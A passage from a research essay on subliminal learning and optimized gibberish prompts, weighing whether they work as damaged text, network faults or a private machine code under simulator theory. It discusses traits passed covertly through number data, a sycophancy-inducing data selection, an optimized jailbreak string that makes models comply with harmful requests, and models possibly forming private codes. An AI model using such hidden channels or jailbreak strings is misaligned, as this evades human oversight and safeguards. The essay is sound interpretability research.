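The effect is also rather fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its weights. The transfer was strongest at an intermediate matrix size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. At the best size, a Qwen student trained with its default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, the rate was 8.9%. If the numbers are in a code, the code barely works outside the context used in training,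 even within one model.

### Searching for the teacher's instruction

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) show in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, in theory, the numbers nevertheless contain enough information to identify the instruction. This is because, as with evil twins, no other system prompt makes the teacher's responses as probable, on average, as the one that produced them. The researchers then tried to recover the instruction by searching for a system prompt that makes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct likely to produce the numbers.

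Greedy Coordinate Gradient and GBDA, both gradient methods, returned gibberish. Two other methods, LARGO and SALVE, train a soft prompt on the numbers and then prompt the same model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it put the trained vectors into words. SALVE builds this text sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that best fit the numbers. The table gives averages over four animals, with five runs for each.

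| System prompt | Loss on the numbers (lower is better) | How often the model names the animal | Runs in which the prompt names the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 4% | |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| Teacher's instruction | 0.410 | 98% | |

GBDA's gibberish fits the numbers almost as well as LARGO's readable prompts do, but it hardly affects the model's favourite animal, so it fails the new-contexts test from the opening section. The search evidently made the numbers more probable in ways that have little to do with the animal.

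That is good evidence that these particular strings only condition the model's output. But GBDA closed only 63% of the gap in loss between no system prompt and the teacher's instruction, so the strings were not close equivalents of the instruction, and a closer match might have carried the preference as well.

The result also helps explain why evil twins so often contain words about their topics. Responses about stars mention stars, so a search can improve its score by adding related words. Adding the word "cat" does much less to improve the score when the responses consist of numbers. When Hu and colleagues used responses that openly reflected an instruction, several of the ordinary searches did recover prompts related to it.

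The trained vectors, by contrast, seem to hold content beyond the numbers. Hu and colleagues trained them only on numbers, yet Qwen's descriptions of them usually led to the right animal. This complements Khashabi and colleagues' work by suggesting that a model's own description can be informative even if the nearest tokens are not. The scoring may explain part of the result, since a search that tries enough animals could find the right one without help from the vectors. Scoring descriptions of untrained vectors in the same way would show how much of the result the scoring explains.

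### Numbers as prompts

Zur, Loftus and colleagues found in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that a number in the prompt can also influence a model without any training. When they told Qwen-2.5 7B that it loved the number 23 and asked for its favourite animal, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas training on numbers worked for 7 of 18 in the original study.

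Their explanation is that some tokens are entangled. A model scores each possible next token $t$ by multiplying its current internal state $h$ with a fixed vector for that token:

$$z_t=u_t\cdot h$$

A model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so the token vectors can't all be independent. If an instruction to love cats moves $h$ by $\epsilon\,u_{\text{cat}}$, the score of a number $n$ changes by $\epsilon\,u_n\cdot u_{\text{cat}}$. When that product is large, the instruction makes the number more likely, and making the number more likely should also make "cat" more likely.

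This resembles a signalling system, because the model's mapping from animals to numbers would match its mapping from numbers to animals. However, *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) found only a weak correlation between the two directions across 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. It was 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in the 70-billion-parameter version, so the pair of 23 and "cat" must be an extreme case.

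The similarity of the fixed vectors also predicted a number's effect less well in the larger model, where the correlation fell from 0.19 to 0.11. In two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into several tokens, Velmurugan found no positive association between the two directions. If Qwen-2.5 splits numbers in the same way, entanglement between two single tokens can't fully explain the link between 23 and cats.

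*Was it owl a dream*, an informal post about one night's experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, reports that an instruction to like a given animal shifted the scores of all number tokens by similar amounts. The supposedly entangled numbers might therefore be only the top end of random variation. One commenter on the post suggests instead that "087", the number that Zur and colleagues link to owls, has that link because it looks like "OWL" written in digits. That would be leftover human language again, though it wouldn't explain 23.

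These prompts may work through a different mechanism from the one that passes on a trait in training. Zur and colleagues found that an animal's entangled numbers usually appear more often in the training data for that animal, but filtering out improbable tokens only reduced the success rate for owls from 60% to about 28%. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, trace the training effect to tokens where teacher and student would make different predictions. Velmurugan states that the prompting results don't identify the mechanism of training.

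### Working on other models

A code private to one model should fail on others, and training on numbers mostly fails to pass traits between different models. Hu and colleagues report that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. But failure to transfer is weaker evidence of a private code than it seems, because the training method can also prevent a student from acquiring a trait, even when the data contains the information. Llama-3 students picked up almost nothing from numbers produced by their own base model, although SALVE could recover the animal from the same data. Adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt during training and testing made the transfer work.

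Optimized prompts, by contrast, often work on other models. Of the 100 twins that Melamed and colleagues found on Vicuna-7B, 71 earned the top rating on that model and 75 did on Gemini Pro. On the other 12 models, between 36 and 71 did. Gemini Pro is more capable, which may hide some advantage for Vicuna, but a code private to Vicuna should have worked much better on Vicuna than on Gemini Pro.

Traits sometimes pass between unrelated models through training data, but the known cases involve richer material than numbers. According to Hu and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues got traits to transfer across models by using questions on a broad range of subjects. Hu and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to search 740,000 existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers and pick the 25,000 that best agreed with a hidden instruction to flatter the user. Training on those pairs made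 four unrelated models more sycophantic as well. The answers were in ordinary language, whose associations all of these models had learned, whereas each model probably has its own accidental links between numbers and animals.

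## What each reading implies for simulator theories

The associations that different models share come from their training text, which people and programs wrote. Simulator theory adds that a model continues a text by imitating whatever produced it. The theory does not easily explain why a nonsensical prompt works, because almost none of the people or programs that produced the training data would have written such a string.

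### The simulator and its characters

A writer known as Janus set out the theory in *Simulators*, a post from September 2022. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, Janus argued that GPT models are simulators and that the characters and events in their output are simulacra. A model can write a villain's lines, for example, without having the villain's aims. Janus distinguished simulators from the kinds of AI that people worried about advanced AI had mostly imagined until then, which were agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions.

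*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a more careful version of the idea, in which a base model predicts which tokens are likely to come next, assuming the text so far comes from the same distribution as the public text on the internet. If the text introduces a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would write.

The model maintains a range of possible characters, though, rather than settling on one, and the range narrows as the text goes on. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to someone playing twenty questions without having picked an object. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues take no position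 on whether the model represents these characters internally.

A formula makes this precise. Let $z$ be a process that could have produced the prompt $p$, such as a textbook author or a spam program. The probability of a continuation $d$ is then

$$P(d\mid p)=\sum_z P(d\mid p,z)\,P(z\mid p),\qquad P(z\mid p)\propto P(p\mid z)\,P(z)$$

Each process contributes its own prediction, weighted by how probable that process is given the prompt. The weight depends on how common the process is in the training data, $P(z)$, and how likely it was to write this prompt, $P(p\mid z)$. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) presents the same sum, one token at a time, as a prominent explanation of how models learn from examples in a prompt. The prompt's probability under each process therefore affects the weights, even though the search for an optimized prompt ignores how probable the prompt is as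 text.

### When inference survives an unnatural prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proved that this kind of inference can work even on prompts that nobody would write. One example is the list "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation without jumping to another person, so the list is improbable as text. GPT-3 still gives "Polish" the highest probability.

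In their mathematical model, a hidden concept $\theta$ determines how each training document unfolds, and the language model has learned the resulting distribution exactly. A prompt contains $n$ examples that all follow the concept $\theta^*$. Compared with $\theta^*$, a rival concept $\theta$ has its prior weight multiplied by

$$\exp\big(n\,r_n(\theta)\big),\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{P(p\mid\theta)}{P(p\mid\theta^*)}$$

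If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks to nothing as the examples accumulate. Xie and colleagues show that this happens when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}KL_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the evidence for $\theta^*$ over the rival in one example of $k$ tokens. The right side bounds how misleading the unnatural jump between examples can be. Longer examples help because they contain more natural text for each jump.

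Nonsensical prompts have jumps nearly everywhere. In the strings that Rakotonirina and colleagues optimized for Pythia, most pairs of neighbouring tokens never occur together in the model's training text. So the proof gives no reason to expect a model to infer the right source from such a string, although it doesn't rule this out.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial data with five concepts. The networks failed to learn from examples in a prompt if the prompt followed a concept that was not in the training data. A side result is more relevant to gibberish. In one setting, a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, predicted held-out text about equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35, but the transformer got 84.7% right on the unnatural prompts and the LSTM got 95.8%. How well a network predicts ordinary text evidently doesn't determine what it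 does with strange text.

### A toy example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, three processes could have written a garbled string. The last two columns give the weight of each process, first if the model doesn't account for damaged text and then if it does.

| Process | Prior | Probability of writing the string | Weight without damaged text | Weight with damaged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
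| Orderly author | 0.9 | $10^{-60}$ | about $10^{-19}$ | about $10^{-20}$ |
| Noise source | 0.09 | $10^{-40}$ | nearly 100% | 8% |
| Damaged copies of orderly text | 0.01 | $10^{-38}$ | not included | 92% |

Without the damaged copies, the noise source gets nearly all the weight, and the model should produce more noise.
Including them should make the model treat the string mostly as a damaged version of something sensible, so an orderly answer can follow. The damaged copies have a low prior, but they get more weight than noise because they reuse real words, which makes them 100 times as likely as noise to produce this string.

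The result is very sensitive to the probabilities assumed for each token. A probability of $10^{-40}$ is roughly the chance of drawing nine particular tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. If the damaging process were 40% less likely to produce each of those nine tokens, its weight would fall from 92% to about 10%. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model, so the theory doesn't yet predict much about any particular string.

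For the model to answer a damaged prompt in clean text, the damage must also stop where the prompt ends. Scanning errors usually run through a whole page, so a base model that recognizes a badly scanned page should continue it with more errors. It should produce clean text only if a new writer takes over, as when someone on a forum answers a misspelled question.

The formula also limits how confidently Vicuna could have recovered the original request from the gibberish about stars. Suppose the model gives a weight $w$ to a process that responds exactly as it would to the plain request $p^*$. The other processes can only add probability, so

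$$P(d\mid p)\ge w\,P(d\mid p^*)\quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)\le-\log w$$

The gibberish has a divergence of 4.4, so $w$ can be at most $e^{-4.4}$, or about 1.2%. If the formula describes Vicuna at all, the model didn't confidently recover that exact request. It could still have put nearly all its weight on someone asking about star formation, spread over many phrasings that each lead to slightly different wording in the reply.

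### Making the formula testable

By itself, the formula is compatible with any behaviour, because one of the processes in the sum could be "whatever writes this string and then explains star formation". The theory rules out some behaviour only if the processes are ones that produced training text and the priors reflect how common that text is.

In *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*, WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025) treat "simulator" as one of several ways of thinking about a language model, alongside "agent" and "tool". They warn that people can sometimes stretch a theory to fit awkward data. That is easy to do here, since anyone who sees Vicuna respond to "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" can propose multilingual spam, a badly converted PDF or a page of search keywords as the source. Such proposals count for more if someone makes them before seeing the output.

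Whether the theory covers gibberish depends on whether any familiar pattern extends to it, not on how improbable it is. At about 5 bits per token, an ordinary sentence of 27 tokens is roughly as improbable as the invented string, and a training set of ten trillion tokens would almost certainly contain neither. Models handle new sentences well because the words and patterns in them are familiar.

### If gibberish works as damaged text

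Simulator theory can easily accommodate nonsensical prompts that work because they resemble damaged human text. The web is full of misspellings, keyword lists and pages in several languages, and a good simulator would have learned what tends to follow them. This may also explain why a base model might continue gibberish with a clean sentence, since many scraped web pages have menu items, tags and bits of code before their first paragraph.

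If this is the explanation, natural kinds of damage, such as typing or scanning errors, should disrupt a model less than equally severe changes that no person or program makes.

One existing result is hard to explain this way. Ungrammatical strings also worked on the small model that Melamed and colleagues trained on children's stories, which presumably contain very little damaged text. The model can't have learned from them that a jumble like "display", "colours", "pear" and "mitten" is a damaged sentence.

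A defender of the theory could reply that a model infers a text's topic separately from its form. Words such as "display" and "colours" would then be evidence about the topic even when the form matches nothing in the training data. Xie and colleagues make a similar suggestion for future work, that if a concept splits into meaning and syntax, a model might handle new combinations of the two.

That would explain the star gibberish fairly well, but it is a weaker theory, because the model would be inferring what the text is about, not who or what wrote it. Older statistical methods that ignore word order can also infer a text's topic.

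### If gibberish exploits faults in the network

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They discuss a nonsensical string that Zou and colleagues optimized to make models comply with harmful requests. They doubt that this string makes the model regard the Assistant as more likely to comply, and they acknowledge that such strings seem to be "in tension with" their account.

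Their explanation is that the string exploits "bugs" in the network, so that the model still simulates the Assistant but does it badly. They compare this to changing how a character in a story behaves by getting them drunk. The search rewarded only a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here's". Once the reply has begun that way, the model continues it as an Assistant that has agreed to help would, as the theory predicts.

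On this view, the string gives the model no information about a source, and simulator theory describes the model well only where the network works properly. This limit is substantial but reasonable, because a malfunction doesn't refute the theory, just as a calculator with a wet circuit board doesn't refute a theory of how calculators add.

The point about openings probably applies to evil twins too. The tokens of a response are evidence about what is going on, so after a sentence or two about collapsing gas clouds, the prompt adds little to the model's predictions. Most of the divergence between a twin and its original should then come from the first few tokens of the response. If the divergence accumulates at the same rate throughout, the gibberish must be having a more lasting effect. Researchers could check this with the probabilities they already use to compute the divergence, but no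 one appears to have published the divergence at each token position.

Any failure can be excused as a bug, a problem that Marks and colleagues partly address with the example of a story in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong or may not know the right temperature, but either way the author is trying to portray the character. If the author instead chose the number as part of a coded message to readers, the dialogue has some other purpose. Marks and colleagues accept that the equivalent in a language model would be evidence against their account.

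*Heads or Tails* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a system simulates something to a given observer if the observer's model of that thing is a causal abstraction of the system. Roughly, the observer's simple account of causes and effects still correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the system.

If Vicuna is simulating an assistant who has received a garbled question about stars, then replacing "stars" with "soil" should change the topic of its answer, while correcting "efect" or replacing the meaningless parts should make little difference. The replacement experiments by Rakotonirina and colleagues support this only partly, because such clear changes were rare and the researchers scored wording rather than topic.

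### If gibberish is a private code

Simulator theory is compatible with a model using its own representations internally. It is also unsurprising if a model can read Morse code or Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, because people and programs use both in the training text. It would be surprising if a string of tokens that belongs to no human language or code conveyed a specific request, because the model would be extracting the content without a source in the training data to infer.

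Marks and colleagues cite a finding by Guo and colleagues that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in the training data. If models find such codes hard to learn even when researchers train them to, a rich code is less likely to appear by accident. But learning a code that someone else designed is a different task from developing one, so the result is only suggestive. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account makes any prediction about models developing a private language for their reasoning.

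The machine-only synonyms that Hewitt and colleagues found are the closest thing so far to a counterexample to simulator theory. If the theory is right, a request for "a lack answer" must be evidence of a situation in which short answers follow. That isn't absurd, since "lack" suggests scarcity, but someone would only think of this explanation after seeing the result.

The theory also doesn't account for rows of dots that give a model room to compute, though they aren't a code. The dots provide no evidence about who wrote the question, so an ideal Bayesian predictor would gain nothing from them.

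### What the chat format contributes

Vicuna receives the gibberish inside formatting that marks it as a user's message and indicates that an assistant's reply comes next. People rarely send pure noise to an assistant, so the prior for noise in the toy example should be lower. If it drops from 0.09 to 0.001, the weight on damaged text rises from 92% to 99.9%. The reply also comes from a different writer than the message, so even if the message is noise, the model should answer with something orderly, such as a request for clarification.

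Marks and colleagues give an example of how much the format matters. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" with the closing lines of a Jupyter notebook, a file that combines text with program code, instead of a poem. Even with the format, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python when a user's message consisted only of "{prompt}". Programmers use "{prompt}" as a placeholder for text that a program will later fill in, so the model apparently treated the whole conversation as part of a script.

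Simulator theory predicts the sort of behaviour seen in the second example. The prompt contains no request, but it has a recognizable place in the training text, and the model continues the document it would come from.

The chat format therefore explains why Vicuna answers the star gibberish in fluent English, so fluency alone isn't evidence that the model has decoded anything. But the format is the same for every message, so it doesn't explain why the answer is about stars.

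Instruction tuning isn't necessary for nonsensical prompts to work either, since searches have found strings that work on base models such as Pythia. Base models could also solve some of Duan and colleagues' scrambled word problems, although the solved examples before each problem probably partly substituted for a chat format. Tuning may still strengthen the effect, but existing studies don't isolate its contribution.

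Tuning does more than indicate that a request has arrived. Marks and colleagues describe a "fine-tuning = conditioning" view, in which further training works like additional evidence, raising the weight of some processes and lowering that of others. A tuned model would then still be a pure predictor, and the formula would apply with new priors.

Marks and colleagues think this view is too strong. In one test, a user describes a coin toss in which heads leads to a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and tails to a harmful one it dislikes. The text breaks off before the result, and the model has to continue the user's message, not the Assistant's reply. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave each result about even odds. A model that only predicted text would have no reason to expect coins to favour the Assistant.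 Other researchers have found internal features that exist only in tuned models, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the features. Some of them respond to particular tokens of the chat template.

To separate the effect of the chat format from the effect of tuning, an experimenter would have to give the same strings to a base model and its tuned version, each with and without the format. If the gibberish about stars doesn't affect the tuned model's output without the format, its effect depends mostly on the format. If the base model's output stays on the topic of stars without the format, neither the format nor tuning is essential. The experimenter would also have to test the plain request in all four conditions, because even an ordinary request for a poem can fail without the format.

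### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The most direct experiment would test what kind of document a base model continues after an evil twin. Researchers could sample a few hundred continuations, without a chat format, from the evil twin and, for comparison, from the plain request and a randomly damaged version of it. People would then sort the continuations without knowing which prompt each one followed. No one appears to have published such a study. The table lists what each account predicts for this experiment and three others.

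| Experiment | Damaged human text | Fault in the network | Private code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a base model's continuations by kind of document | Spam, keyword lists and bad scans about the right topic | Text about the right topic, but from no kind of document in which the string would occur | The same kinds of document as after the plain request |
| Correct the spelling, translate foreign words and delete the debris | The string works at least as well | It works less well or not at all | It works less well or not at all |
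| Add damaged text to clean training data and train again | Closer twins become easier to find | Little change | Little change |
| Compare a network with the exact formula on artificial data | They agree, even on optimized strings | They disagree on optimized strings | They disagree, but the strings keep their content in new tasks |

The repair experiment is the easiest to run, since it needs only an existing model and someone to edit the strings. If the edited strings still work, that would show that the readable parts are enough. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the editor may have misread a fragment or deleted something that mattered.

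The comparison on artificial data would test simulator theory most precisely. With data like that of Xie and colleagues, researchers know every source and its prior, so they can calculate what an ideal predictor would do after any string. They could then search for optimized prompts on a trained network and measure how far its predictions depart from the ideal. They would also need to test random strings, because the search will tend to find strings where the network is most wrong. A large gap only on optimized strings would mean that the faults are real but rare. If the gap were similar on random strings, the network would match the ideal predictor only near its training data.

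Retraining a large model is too expensive, but the model that Melamed and colleagues trained on children's stories is small enough to retrain. Someone could train one copy on the original stories and another on the same stories with a few percent misspelled, shuffled or cut into fragments, and with a clean ending after each damaged passage. If searches with the same budget then found much closer twins on the second copy, the damaged text in its training data would be the likely reason.
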